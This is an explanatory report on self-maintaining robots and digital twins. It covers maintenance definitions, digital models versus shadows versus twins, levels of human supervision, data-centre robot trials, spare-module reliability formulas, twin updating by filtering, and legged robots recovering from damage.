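# Self-maintaining robots with digital twins: how they are verified and supervised as human involvement shrinks

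## What self-maintaining robots and digital twins are

A self-maintaining robot detects, diagnoses and corrects its own wear or faults without a person starting or directing the work. Many designs use a digital twin, which is a model of one particular robot that is updated with live data from that robot and can send decisions back to it. According to *Self Maintenance*, a topic page from IEEE, the engineers' professional body, the field grew out of aerospace and military work, where technicians often cannot reach the machine. A technician who repairs a machine also inspects it, so when no technician is involved, somebody needs another way to know that the diagnosis was right and that the machine is fit to return to work.

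In an invented example, an operator runs 100 wheeled inspection robots on unmanned offshore substations, which collect power from wind turbines at sea and send it ashore. Each robot has four replaceable wheel modules and a partner robot that can swap them, and the supervisors work on shore. A healthy wheel motor draws 4.0 amperes (A) at cruising speed, and the motors must stay below 100 °C. On one robot, a bearing in one wheel motor is wearing out. Sending a technician requires a boat or helicopter and decent weather, so the operator would much rather have the robots deal with the bearing themselves.

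### Maintenance, with and without people

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, defines maintenance in its vocabulary entry *maintenance* (2015) as all the technical and management actions that keep an item in working order or return it to that state. A note to the entry includes supervision among these actions. By that definition, a robot that changes a wheel while a person on shore supervises it has taken over only part of the maintenance.

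The familiar kinds of maintenance differ in what triggers the work. IEC's *scheduled maintenance* (2024) follows a timetable, so the operator replaces every wheel module after a fixed period, whatever its condition. IEC's *condition-based maintenance* (2024) is preventive work based on an assessment of physical condition. An operator's observation counts as an assessment, even without a computer, so a technician who hears a bearing grinding and replaces it is doing condition-based maintenance. IEC's *predictive maintenance of an item* (2023) adds a forecast, made by applying mathematical or statistical methods to monitoring data, so work can be due on a date that wasn't in any timetable.

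Much of this can run by itself. The 2023 draft of IEC's standard *Predictive maintenance of industrial automation equipment and systems* (2025) covered condition monitoring, fault diagnosis and the prediction of remaining useful life, the estimated operating time before a part no longer does its job. But software can do all of that while a person still makes the repair. In *An overview of self-engineering systems*, Brooks and Roy (2021) complain that research on condition monitoring and on predictive and preventive maintenance still leaves the intervention to humans.

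Self-maintenance differs from other kinds of maintenance in who does the work, though the timing can be the same. IEEE treats condition-based and predictive methods as parts of self-maintenance if the system acts on the results itself.

Brooks and Roy set a stricter test for what they call self-engineering. The system must at least partly restore function that it has lost or is about to lose, without human intervention. Its designers must have built in this ability from the start to reduce maintenance or to make the system last longer or cope better. The offshore robot fits this test poorly on its own because it cannot change its own wheel. The robot and its partner are self-maintaining only as a pair.

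A self-maintaining system can reasonably be defined to include more than a single robot. *Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation* (2025) applies the idea to a whole laboratory, whose components include robots, transporters, machines and humans. In its scenario, a scientist gives one instruction, to replace the growth medium when cells reach 80% density, and the laboratory handles the refilling and troubleshooting that would otherwise occupy a full team. This is a proposal, and the saving in staff is part of the scenario rather than a measured result.

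An early machine called self-maintaining was a photocopier designed to keep working when faults occurred. *Development of Self-Maintenance Photocopiers* (Shimomura, Tanigawa and colleagues, 1995) describes how it used a model to diagnose faults and plan repairs. According to Brooks and Roy, the copier reached the market in 1994, but this line of work concentrated on control systems that adapt to preserve a function and did not extend to physically repairing parts.

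Most engineers today would call that self-adaptation, which means that a system changes its own software, settings or behaviour in response to a change in itself or its surroundings. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (Sartaj, Esterle and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that looks ahead to 2030, describes a laboratory incubator with a digital twin. When someone opened the lid, the twin recalibrated its model and retuned the heating controller, and the incubator stayed stable without human help. This was adaptation rather than maintenance, because the system adjusted to the open lid instead of closing it.

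In the same way, the offshore robot could slow down and shift load to its three good wheels. This may be sensible and may keep the robot working for weeks longer, but the bearing stays worn. The boundary is less clear when the fault is in software. IEEE counts restarting a failed process as self-repair, whereas CEN's *Maintenance* (2017), the European maintenance vocabulary, leaves out terms that apply only to software. Robots also have a complication that servers don't. Sartaj and colleagues point out that a robot's body can change during operation and the software has to keep up with it. Swapping a wheel is a small example of such a change.

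### Models, shadows and twins

The idea of a digital twin came from product engineering and aerospace. *A Comprehensive Review of Digital Twin* (2022) traces one much-cited version to Michael Grieves, who described a physical object, a virtual counterpart and the data connecting them. For aerospace, it draws on a 2012 definition by Glaessgen of NASA and Stargel of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research.

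Since then people have applied the word to nearly anything with a 3D picture in it. The most useful way of tidying up comes from Kritzinger and Karner (2018), in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, who sorted the literature by how closely the digital object and the physical one are connected. Pfeiffer, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems*, spell out the scheme:

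- A **digital model** has no automatic data flow in either direction. A computer-aided design file of a car is one, and so is the design file of the offshore robot's wheel module.
- A **digital shadow** receives data automatically from the physical object but sends nothing back. Pfeiffer and colleagues give the example of a car's dashboard. Offshore, it would be a model on shore that follows each motor's current and temperature, with a person acting on what it shows.
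- A **digital twin** has automatic flow both ways. If the model can lower the robot's speed limit when a motor runs hot, it is a twin.

By this standard, Kritzinger and Karner found little writing about actual twins and more about models and shadows. Their review is eight years old and covers only manufacturing, but overclaiming continues. *Digital Twin* (2019) listed publications by both the level of integration they claimed and the level they had. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026), which concerns computing rather than robots, judges it highly unlikely on cybersecurity grounds that a twin could control the system. It therefore describes a shadow but still calls it a "twin".

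The term "digital twin" is used loosely, but sources also disagree about what counts as sending something back to the physical system. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026) accepts recommendations as well as corrections and control. The 2022 review requires an automatic return path for control, but in maintenance it allows the path to run through the people who carry out the work. The stricter scheme would class that maintenance system as a digital shadow, because it relies on a technician to act on its output. The stricter reading is better for safety because it separates systems whose mistaken commands can move a machine from those whose mistaken recommendations have no effect until a person acts on them.

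One piece of software can also be both. In the reference model of Pfeiffer and colleagues, each link between an element of the model and a feature of the machine has its own direction. The offshore operator could let the software set the speed limit but keep the link for wheel swaps one-way, so that wheels are swapped only if somebody on shore orders it.

### How a shadow becomes a twin

Sartaj and colleagues chose not to separate shadows from twins in their own definition because, in their view, twins start out as shadows with a human involved, and autonomy can follow once people trust the two-way connection enough. They imagine autonomy arriving gradually, as with self-driving cars.

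This account of how engineers work is plausible, but it combines an observation with a guess about the future. The agenda gives no figures or threshold for sufficient trust. The offshore operator could run the software in shadow mode for a year and compare the wheel swaps it would have ordered with those shore staff ordered. Good agreement would be decent evidence about the diagnosis but almost no evidence about the return path, because no command would have travelled down it that year. The trial therefore could not reveal failures in which a correct diagnosis reaches the wrong robot or the wrong wheel.

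### Once round the loop

Self-adaptive systems commonly follow the MAPE-K loop, in which they monitor, analyse, plan and execute using a shared store of knowledge. The loop comes from IBM's work on self-managing computers. Kephart and Chess set out the vision in 2003, describing systems that run themselves according to an administrator's goals. The slides of IBM Research's *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges* (2005) show the four steps arranged around the knowledge. The following example takes the worn wheel motor through one pass of the loop, using invented numbers throughout.

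**Monitor.** The robot records current, speed and temperature for its four motors. One of them draws 4.6 A at cruising speed.

**Analyse.** The twin predicted 4.0 A, so the residual (the sensor reading minus the prediction) is 0.6 A. This alone does not show wear, because a motor's power use also varies significantly with the payload and with whether the robot is driving one wheel or both, according to *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2023), a simulation study. If all four offshore motors read high, the robot is probably climbing or carrying something, whereas a high reading from only one suggests a problem with the bearing. Heating in the windings grows with the square of the current, so 15% more current produces about 32% more heat there and brings the motor closer to the 100 °C limit.

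**Plan.** The software picks a response. It might slow the robot down, let it finish the current inspection round and then have the partner robot swap the module. The MAPLE-K loop, an extended version of the cycle, adds a "legitimate" step after planning to check the plan before it is carried out.

**Execute.** The robot slows down, drives to its partner and gets a new wheel module.

**Knowledge.** The store holds the twin's model, the wear history and a record of the swap. Someone has to make sure the swap record reaches the model, or the twin will keep predicting the behaviour of the wheel that was removed.

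Then monitoring starts again, and if the new motor draws 4.0 A, the repair seems to have worked. Brooks and Roy ask whether the original monitoring system should judge the repair, or an independent one that measures something else. Suppose the bearing was fine and the current sensor, which sits inside the wheel module, was reading 0.6 A too high. The swap removes both the healthy bearing and the faulty sensor, so the reading drops to 4.0 A and the log records an unnecessary bearing repair as a success. An independent vibration measurement before the swap might have caught the error.

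In *From Digital Twins to Digital Twin Prototypes* (2024), a digital shadow covers only the monitoring and analysis steps of this cycle, not planning or execution. People often carry out the final step even when the rest is automatic. In the swarm simulation, the robots detect their own faults and return to a maintenance area, where the study assumes a human repairs them.

### Verification and validation

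In this report, verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, while validation means checking whether the specification, or the model behind it, is right for the real world.

Suppose the specification requires the software to stop a motor before the temperature in the twin reaches 100 °C. Engineers can verify that the software does this, perhaps even prove it mathematically. Then salt builds up on the motor housing, the motor sheds less heat, and the real windings run 15 degrees hotter than the twin's. When the twin shows 90 °C, the motor is at 105 °C and over its limit, even though the software has met its specification. Verifying the software further would not have helped, because the error is in the model. An accurate thermal model is also little use if a programming mistake sends the stop command to the wrong wheel.

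Sartaj and colleagues list assurance after an adaptation among the open problems. This is a problem because evidence that engineers gathered before a change describes the robot as it was then. Human maintenance also includes some validation that nobody writes down. A technician who opens up the wheel sees the salt, but software that compares the motor only with its own model cannot detect salt without a sensor for it.

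### Three degrees of human involvement

People can hand maintenance to a robot in stages. A person can approve each action, watch with the power to veto it, or be told about it afterwards.

**A person approves each action.** The robot reports a suspect bearing and proposes replacing it, then waits for a supervisor on shore to agree. The supervisor can't inspect the part directly, as a technician would, and has to judge from the robot's data. Whether this counts as self-maintenance is debatable. Brooks and Roy's ban on human intervention would exclude it, but IEEE rules out only people who initiate or direct the recovery, and a supervisor who approves a finished plan arguably does neither.

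**A person watches and can veto.** The robot announces the swap and goes ahead unless someone objects, so there is no longer a guarantee that a person considered the action before it began. If the supervisor is asleep or the link to shore is down, the robot carries on, whereas one that needs approval would wait. The veto works only if the supervisor has time to notice the announcement, understand it and get a reply back, which depends partly on how many other robots need attention.

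**A person is told afterwards.** The supervisor can't stop the action but can still prevent the next one. This may be enough for a reduced speed limit, since anyone can raise the limit again. Mistakes in a wheel swap are harder to correct. If the partner robot damages the mounting, the robot being repaired is already stuck when the report reaches shore. If the mistake is in software that all 100 robots share, other robots may have started their own wheel swaps before anybody has read the first report.

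## Choosing which maintenance to hand over

An operator can hand over some maintenance tasks and keep others. The offshore operator could let its robots charge themselves and restart crashed software, but still send a technician for every worn bearing. Operators can sensibly base the choice on what robots already do without people, which so far isn't much. Most of the recent evidence comes from data centres, where robots maintain servers and cables rather than each other.

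### What robots maintain today

Charging is the easiest of these tasks, though it still takes up working time. Workers at Meta complain that autonomous robots spend far too long charging, according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*. Swapping in a charged battery would cut the wait, but that is module replacement, a harder task that requires a spare battery, a suitable connector and something to do the swapping.

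Software recovery is routine for servers, at least by Cloudflare's account. *Autonomous hardware diagnostics and recovery at scale* (2024) describes how the internet company automated its handling of broken servers across a network spanning more than 310 cities. Meta also uses a finger-like robot to press the power button on machines such as Mac minis. Robots are harder to restart safely than servers because a robot that fails to come back may have stopped on a ramp or in front of a door.

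Cleaning has reached the prototype stage. *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft Research robot that cleans fibre-optic connectors. The examples of calibration are weaker. The incubator whose twin recalibrated its own model was a laboratory system. *Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation* presents a design concept for an automated laboratory that would check for itself that items are in the right place.

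Module replacement has moved from development into supervised trials. In *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?*, Xie and Li (2023) validated an inspection robot with a digital twin in a real data centre. People still handled the robot's errors, rechecked some equipment and replaced failed parts, while robots that could swap a faulty disk were still in development. By August 2026, Meta was testing robots from three suppliers on swapping network cables, restarting servers and reseating hardware in Iowa and Ohio, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on WIRED magazine's interviews with current and former workers.

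These are trials, and Techstrong IT says the robots still depend on human supervision and are limited by speed and battery life. Meta's routine deployments are simpler, such as a self-driving tugger that moves server racks and a wheeled robot that tracks inventory. According to the technology site tbreak, Meta is also testing whether the inventory robot can spot failures, but its camera can't tell red indicator lights from green ones, so people still do some of those checks.

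The 80% figure in TechRadar's headline deserves less attention than it will get, because it comes from one unnamed employee who fears that robots could replace that share of the technicians. Meta's spokesperson said that the country needs more workers, not fewer. Neither statement measures what the robots can do.

### Microsoft's self-maintaining data centres

Hong and colleagues call a system self-maintaining if its software can control robots that service and repair its hardware. These robots, like the partner robot offshore, count as part of the system.

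They started with optical transceivers, the plug-in devices that turn electrical signals into light for a fibre-optic cable. When a network link fails, or "flaps" between working and losing data, a technician tries the cheap, easily reversed steps first. The first is to reseat the transceiver by pulling it out, waiting a few seconds and pushing it back in. This reboots the device and may improve the electrical contact. If the link soon fails again, the technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the fibre. The next steps are to replace the transceiver, then the cable, and finally the network card or switch.

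Microsoft's prototypes cover the early steps. One robot uses cameras to find the right port, slides its gripper between the cables and pulls the transceiver out by its tab without pressing on the fibre. A separate cleaning unit detaches the cable, inspects both parts, cleans them with wet and dry methods, checks them again and puts them back together. It inspects eight fibre cores in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, and the whole operation takes a few minutes. If the unit can't verify that a part is clean, it requests human help. Hong and colleagues give no success rate, so it is unclear how many dirty connectors pass inspection.

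The abstract also mentions replacing fibre-optic cables, but according to the body of the paper, this is not a current focus because it would involve laying new fibre.

Hong and colleagues adapted the levels used for self-driving cars. At Level 0, technicians do everything by hand, and four stages of automation follow:

- **Level 1, operator assistance.** A technician operates the device, for example by plugging a transceiver into the cleaning unit.
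- **Level 2, partial automation.** Robots do specialised tasks under human supervision or by remote control.
- **Level 3, high automation.** Robots do whole tasks from start to finish with limited supervision.
- **Level 4, full automation.** Robots do every repair in the data centre without supervision. Designers could then pack the halls for density and energy efficiency, because nobody would need to walk through them.

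The team was exploring robots between Levels 2 and 3 but described even the basic robotics for Levels 1 and 2 as challenging. It considered a fully self-maintaining data centre many years away. Large cloud providers use tens of transceiver designs, which fit standard sockets but differ in the shape, material and stiffness of the end that a person grasps. Dense cables hide the target from the cameras. The prototypes work at a single rack, so they need a way to travel between racks, and the team had not settled how they could safely share the aisles with people. The data centre hardware probably has to change to suit robots, which takes years in buildings full of existing equipment.

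Touching the hardware can also do damage. Moving one cable can make neighbouring cables lose data, which Hong and colleagues call a cascading failure. They want the software to use information about which cables a robot will touch to reroute traffic beforehand.

They also believe that Levels 3 and 4 will be easier once Level 2 works. The paper offers no evidence for this, and there is a decent reason to doubt it. Good results at Level 2 may partly reflect the supervisor, who can catch mistakes that a Level 4 robot would have to catch itself.

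In more recent work from Microsoft, one robot arm moved cables out of the way and another inserted a transceiver into the cleared port, both in simulation and in physical experiments. This was a demonstration, and Microsoft still describes the self-maintaining data centre as a goal on its website.

### Robots that replace each other's modules

A technician can maintain the robots in a data centre. At a nuclear waste site, that may be impossible, because radioactive contamination makes it undesirable to take a robot out for maintenance. *Concepts of Self-maintaining Robots and Their Design* (Shi and Veres, 2021) sets out a theory for this case, in which a team of robots diagnoses and replaces its own failed modules.

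A team is self-maintaining at "robustness level *k*" if it can identify and replace all failed modules whenever up to *k* fail at the same time. If the offshore partner's arm counts as a module, the pair doesn't reach even level 1, because nothing else on the substation can replace a broken arm. Shi and Veres warn that a team with no working manipulator can usually no longer maintain itself.

Designers must also choose how big a module should be. A large module with a clear function is simple to replace. Replacing a small component wastes less, but the robot must locate the fault more precisely and work with a part that is harder to handle. The offshore robot discards a whole wheel module, including the motor, because of one faulty bearing. That may still be cheaper than building a robot that can change bearings in a salty room.

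Spare modules stay unused on "cold standby", so they don't wear out, and robots of similar design can share them. Sharing works badly over long distances, such as between substations separated by open sea, so each robot there may need its own store nearby. People still restock the stores.

For one type of module on one robot, Shi and Veres calculate the probability of keeping that function going until time *t* as:

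$$R(t)=e^{-\lambda t}+p\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{e^{-\lambda t}(\lambda t)^k}{k!}$$

Here λ is the failure rate, *n* is the number of modules including the one in use, and *p* is the probability that the team detects a failure and replaces the module. The paper describes *n* as the number of spares alone, but the sum would then leave out the last spare. The first term is the chance that the original module never fails. Each term in the sum is the chance of exactly *k* failures, which the team can survive if it has enough spares and the replacements work.

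As an invented example, suppose an offshore wheel module fails once on average during a deployment, so λ*t* = 1, and there are two spares. Without spares, the wheel has a 37% chance of working throughout the deployment. With two spares, the chance is 92% if detection and replacement are perfect, and 89% if *p* is 0.95. Unlimited spares would raise the 89% only to about 97%, because a spare can't help if the robot misses the failure or doesn't replace the module correctly.

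The formula gives a slightly high result because it applies *p* only once, however many replacements the robot needs. If each replacement independently has a 95% chance of success, the chance that two in a row succeed is only 90%, and the result falls from 89% to 88%. The gap grows with the number of replacements. The formula also combines detection and replacement in one number, so it treats a fault that the robot escalates the same as one that nobody notices.

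Shi and Veres calculate a robot's reliability by multiplying the results for all its types of module. A team's reliability depends on how many robots the job needs. If two robots each have a 90% chance of surviving, there is a 99% chance that at least one does, but only an 81% chance that both do, as a wheel swap offshore requires.

In their worked example, an optimisation program chose modules for six robots by trading cost against reliability. The calculated reliability was close to 1 after 60 months and still above 0.9 after 120 months. But this assumes failure rates of 0.0012 to 0.0079 per month, or average module lifetimes of roughly 10 to 70 years, which is optimistic for machines working in nuclear waste. The result was not tested on physical robots.

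### Repairing and rebuilding in the laboratory

Repairing a damaged part is rarer than replacing the module that contains it, and it works best when the designers have chosen a material that can recover. *VSL-Skin* (2026) describes a robot skin containing small metal struts that melt at a low temperature. After an overload fractures a strut, one heating cycle restores its function. For worse damage, the demonstration relied on ordinary workshop repair, which involved trimming away broken cells, gluing the skin and fitting it to a robot arm.

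Another approach leaves the physical work to the owner. In *Toward User-Mediated Self-Repair in Ubiquitous Robots Through Goal-Oriented Agentic AI* (2026), a robot guided people through a wiring repair in which the correct connections depended on the colour of a sticker. This could help somebody repair a wearable device at home, but it is no use at an unmanned substation.

A robot that rebuilds itself from spare parts has to identify what is missing, fetch the right part and attach it. Laboratory machines have mostly done only some of these steps. The bricks in *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (2025) can recognise the shape they form together, but they can't move, so active self-repair is left to future work. Each leg in *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) has its own power, processing, sensing and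 motor, and can jump alone, but people rearrange the legs by hand.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) got further with the assembly in *Robotic Budding*. Their robot docks magnetically with a series of spare modules to build a second robot of the same structure, which then separates from it. They did this with a three-module "trilobite" and a five-module "seal". However, a human operator steers the parent robot, and the team lists autonomous control and repeated independent trials as future work. The demonstrations are therefore good evidence that the connectors work, but almost no evidence of self-maintenance.

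Two other projects address how much outside help robots need. In *Robot Metabolism* (2024), modular robots grow by taking parts from their surroundings or from other robots, and outside help may come only from robots made of the same components. The offshore pair would break that rule whenever a boat delivered new wheel modules. *Stress-Sharing for Decentralized Fault Repair in Modular Spacecraft* (2026) removes the central coordinator. Its approach is inspired by wound healing, in which cells respond to local conditions, and builds on earlier work in which units coordinate by exchanging information about their internal strain.

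### Factories with the lights off

Some factories already run with nobody on the floor, but Singh (2026), in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, finds that the convincing cases are in high-volume work with little variety. A machining cell that makes one part for weeks can run unattended overnight if it has robot loaders, automatic measurement and monitoring of tool wear. Even then, a single fixture drifting out of tolerance can disrupt production.

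In the interviews Singh draws on, maintenance practitioners describe many pilot projects but few large deployments of digital twins. Many of the "twins" in factories are digital shadows, so a person has to monitor them.

Леви's Russian newspaper column *Окончательное решение остается за человеком* ("The final decision rests with a person") describes tools that Siemens and Nvidia are developing for an AI-run factory. The companies have shown the first of these tools at a working plant in Erlangen, Germany. The software proposes production plans and tests them on a digital copy of the plant. Here too, a person makes the final decision, and a fully autonomous factory is still a goal.

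None of this includes a count of maintenance workers. A factory that runs empty at night may still have a large maintenance staff in the morning, so testing a lights-out claim would require counting maintenance workers before and after the change, including contractors and people on call. Without those counts, the claim shows that production can continue through an unstaffed shift, but not whether the plant needs fewer people to maintain it.

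### What to hand over first

The evidence favours handing over tasks one at a time. Four questions are useful for each task. Can somebody undo it? Would anyone notice a botched result? What harm could follow? And how soon could a person arrive? For the invented offshore robots, the answers might look like this:

| Task | Can it be undone? | Would a bad result show? | Possible harm | Can the robot wait for a person? |
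|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging | Yes | Yes, the battery stays low | A stranded robot | Only until the battery runs out |
| Restarting software | Usually | Usually, in how the robot drives | A collision if it restarts badly | Yes, if it has stopped safely |
| Recalibrating a current sensor | Yes, with the old settings saved | Possibly not | Missed faults later | Yes |
| Swapping a wheel module | Not if the mounting breaks | A loose wheel would, a wrong diagnosis might not | A stranded robot and a wasted module | Usually |
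| Gluing a cracked mounting | No | Perhaps only when it breaks again | A lost wheel near electrical equipment | Yes, if parked |

Charging and restarting software are good tasks to hand over first. Recalibration is riskier, even though it only changes settings, because it can hide a fault. If the robot adjusts its current sensor until a worn motor reads a healthy 4.0 A, the alarm stops but the bearing keeps wearing. The operator should have an independent measurement before handing over recalibration.

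The wheel swap needs more thought because a person may take days to reach the substation in bad weather. That delay makes an automatic repair more valuable, but it also means a botched repair stays in place for longer. If the robot can park safely, the operator loses little by having somebody on shore approve the swap first.

Microsoft's reseating task does well on most of these questions. A robot can repeat it, and a dead link is easy to see. But a flapping link can work perfectly just after the repair and fail again when the temperature changes, so one successful test at that point doesn't prove the repair will last.

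### The failures nobody sees

Suppose the operator has handed over most tasks. The 100 robots each run all year, or 8,760 hours, and fail once per 1,000 hours on average, which gives 876 failures a year. The robots repair 95% of these, or about 832, without help. They escalate 4%, or about 35, to people on shore. The remaining 1%, or about 9, go unnoticed because the robot either missed the fault or recorded a failed repair as a success.

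Now suppose that the robots get better at repair while the unnoticed share stays at 1%:

| Repaired unaided | Escalated to people | Unnoticed | Unnoticed as a share of all unrepaired failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (701) | 19% (166) | 1% (9) | 5% |
| 95% (832) | 4% (35) | 1% (9) | 20% |
| 98% (858) | 1% (9) | 1% (9) | 50% |

The number of unnoticed failures hasn't changed, but they now make up half of the remaining failures, up from a twentieth. Better repair has removed the failures that people would have dealt with anyway. It may also have removed some chances to find the others, since a technician who visits for one fault can spot another. An unnoticed fault lasts until somebody looks for it. If technicians inspect every robot once a year and find every fault, an unnoticed fault lasts six months on average, so about four robots are working with an unnoticed fault at any given time.

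A falling number of escalations can therefore be misleading. For example, a software update could raise successful repairs from 95% to 97% and cut escalations from 4% to 1%, but also raise unnoticed failures from 1% to 2%. The update would look like a success because people on shore would see 9 failures a year instead of 35, but unnoticed failures would rise from about 9 to about 18 a year.

The operator can measure the unnoticed share only by checking many robots that appear to be fine. If all 9 unnoticed failures in the original case are botched repairs, they are among the 841 repairs logged as successful. Rechecking 50 of those repairs at random would give only about a 43% chance of finding at least one of the botched ones.

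## Building the twin and keeping it accurate

A digital twin helps with maintenance only while its predictions stay close to the real robot's behaviour. That behaviour changes as tyres wear down, grease thickens in the cold or people fit heavier cameras. Engineers use the term "drift" for the growing gap between the twin and the robot, and they limit it by adjusting the twin with live data. Those adjustments can also hide a worn bearing, as can recalibrating the current sensor.

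### What the twin contains

In 2012, NASA defined a vehicle's digital twin as a combination of the best available physical models, sensor updates and the history of the fleet, according to *Knowledge Equivalence in Digital Twins of Intelligent Systems* (Zhang, Bahsoon and colleagues, 2022). The invented offshore robot's twin would hold its geometry (wheel diameters and the position of each module) and its dynamics (how mass, motors and friction determine movement and heat). It would also hold a model of wear, which might include how much bearing friction grows per kilometre, and a history of parts, including what happened to other wheel modules from the same batch.

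No twin holds everything about its robot. Kapteyn, Pretorius and Willcox (2020), in *A Probabilistic Graphical Model Foundation for Enabling Predictive Digital Twins at Scale*, separate the physical state, everything true of the machine, from the digital state, the parameters the twin tracks. The digital state has to include whatever matters for the decision but stay small enough to estimate from the available sensors. It can leave out scratched paint, but the salt that made the offshore motor run 15 degrees too hot is a harder case, because live data could correct the twin's error only if the digital state included how quickly the motor sheds heat.

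A fleet can share most of this. The 100 offshore robots could all use one set of motor equations, with a separate friction value for each of their 400 wheel motors.

### One cycle of prediction and correction

The core of the twin is a pair of equations. The state equation predicts what the robot will do next, and the sensor equation predicts what the sensors should read:

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t,\theta_t)+w_t$$

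$$y_t=h(x_t,u_t,\theta_t)+v_t$$

Here *x* is the state, meaning things that change from minute to minute, such as motor temperature. The commands sent to the robot are *u*, and the sensor readings are *y*. The parameters θ change slowly, and bearing friction is one of them. The terms *w* and *v* stand for what the model leaves out and for sensor noise. A third equation, θ*ₜ*₊₁ = θ*ₜ* + *qₜ*, lets the parameters wander a little at each step. In the same notation, with *ŷ* for the predicted reading, the residual is:

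$$r_t=y_t-\hat{y}_t$$

Suppose the offshore motor needs 3.0 A to move the robot at cruising speed, plus some current to overcome friction in the bearing. In a healthy motor, friction takes 1.0 A, which gives the usual 4.0 A. Each minute, the motor heats up by 0.25 degrees times the square of the current, and it cools by a tenth of the difference between its temperature and the 20 °C air. With these invented numbers, one cycle goes as follows:

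1. **Predict.** The twin starts with friction at 1.0 A and the motor at 60 °C. It predicts a current of 4.0 A. Heating and cooling both come to 4 degrees, so it predicts that the temperature will stay at 60 °C.
2. **Compare.** A minute later, the sensors read 4.6 A and 61.3 °C. The residuals are 0.6 A and 1.3 degrees.
3. **Weigh.** The twin calculates how much of each residual to act on. This fraction, the gain, is *K* = *P*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the variance of the prediction and *R* is the variance of the sensor noise. If the predicted current has a standard deviation of 0.02 A and the sensor noise 0.06 A, the gain is 0.1. For temperature, suppose the two are equally uncertain, so the gain is 0.5.
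4. **Correct.** Friction rises by a tenth of 0.6 A, to 1.06 A. The temperature estimate rises by half of 1.3 degrees, to 60.65 °C.
5. **Repeat.** The correction reduces the uncertainty, and the allowance for wandering parameters increases it again. The next predicted current is 4.06 A.

This is a simplified Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating quantities that sensors can't measure directly. A full version would adjust the friction and temperature estimates together, since faster motor heating than predicted is also evidence of extra friction.

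If the readings stay at 4.6 A, the friction estimate climbs towards 1.6 A. A 15% rise in current therefore corresponds to a 60% rise in friction, which makes friction the more useful number to watch. However, the calculation attributes the whole rise to friction because friction is the only unknown in the equation for current. If the robot were climbing a ramp, the 3.0 A would be wrong, and the twin would record the slope as bearing wear.

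### Physics-based, learned and mixed twins

The motor equations are physics-based, meaning that an engineer wrote them and every number in them has a physical meaning. Larger physics-based twins often rely on partial differential equations for things like heat flow and stress. Computers solve these approximately at points on a grid, as Su, Zhou and colleagues explain in their survey *Digital Twin AI* (2026). Physics-based twins need relatively few measurements from each robot, and they can give sensible answers in conditions that nobody has measured, provided the same physics applies. They go wrong where the engineer left something out of the equations.

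A learned twin replaces the equations with a neural network or another statistical model, which engineers train on recordings of the robot. It can capture effects that nobody thought to write down, but it needs plenty of data and can fail badly in conditions that the data didn't cover. Its internal numbers also have no individual meaning, so a network could predict a current of 4.6 A perfectly without containing any number that a technician could read as friction.

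Mixed twins combine the two. Su and colleagues describe physics-informed neural networks, which engineers train with a single error score that penalises both mismatches with the data and violations of the physical equations. A simpler mixture keeps the equations and trains a small network to predict their errors. This would probably suit the offshore robot best, with physics for the motor and a learned correction for cold grease. But engineers would need to monitor the correction too, because it could learn the effects of bearing wear along with those of the grease.

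### Robots that learn their own bodies

Some laboratory robots build the model themselves by moving and recording what happens. This matters most after damage, when the designers' model no longer matches the robot.

Bongard, Zykov and Lipson showed this in 2006 with a four-legged robot that lost part of a leg. The robot kept several candidate models of its body. It chose the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, carried it out, and adjusted the models to match the result. After about 15 such tests, it used the best model to search in simulation for a new way to walk. Bongard told Scientific American that he wanted few tests because a damaged planetary rover that tried hundreds of thousands of movements could damage itself further or fall off a cliff. The magazine describes five-second test movements, so 15 would take little more than a minute, although the computing took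 much longer.

The robot walked forward again, but the method was unreliable. Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, point out that only about half of the runs produced a correct model. In those runs, an undamaged robot was working out its body plan from scratch, which is harder than finding one shortened leg. They also note that the walking patterns worked worse on the real robot than in simulation, probably because the model handled slipping and friction poorly.

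Their own six-legged robot keeps the model of its undamaged body instead of updating it. It learns which movements turn out differently in reality than in the model, and avoids them. It therefore rejects a gait that depends on a broken leg but accepts one that holds the leg off the ground. After 25 physical tests and about 20 minutes, the robot walked better than with the other methods they tried, including Bongard's.

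Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, cut the time further by doing most of the work in advance. Before deployment, a simulation built a map of about 13,000 gaits and their expected speeds. After damage, the robot tries a promising gait, measures its speed and revises its predictions for similar gaits. It stops when a gait reaches more than 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait. With a damaged leg or two, this typically took 66 seconds and eight trials. The median speeds, in metres per second, were:

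| Condition of the robot | Standard gait | Gait found by the robot | Share of undamaged speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 | 100% |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 | 75% |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 | 69% |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 | 53% |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 | 94% |

The last column compares each result with the 0.32 m/s that the undamaged robot reached by the same method. These are good results from 40 experiments per condition. The makeshift repair is the most interesting case for maintenance, because the standard gait moved the repaired robot at only half the normal speed. A repaired robot may therefore need a new model even if every leg works.

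In *Adaptive Prior Selection for Repertoire-based Online Adaptation in Robotics* (2019), a damaged six-legged robot had to walk around a wooden box to a goal. It reached the goal in all eight runs and, in the best result, recovered 88% of its capability, measured by travel time.

Cully and colleagues' map is a twin only in a loose sense. It predicts how well each gait will work but doesn't identify the damage, so a maintainer couldn't use it to work out which leg to replace.

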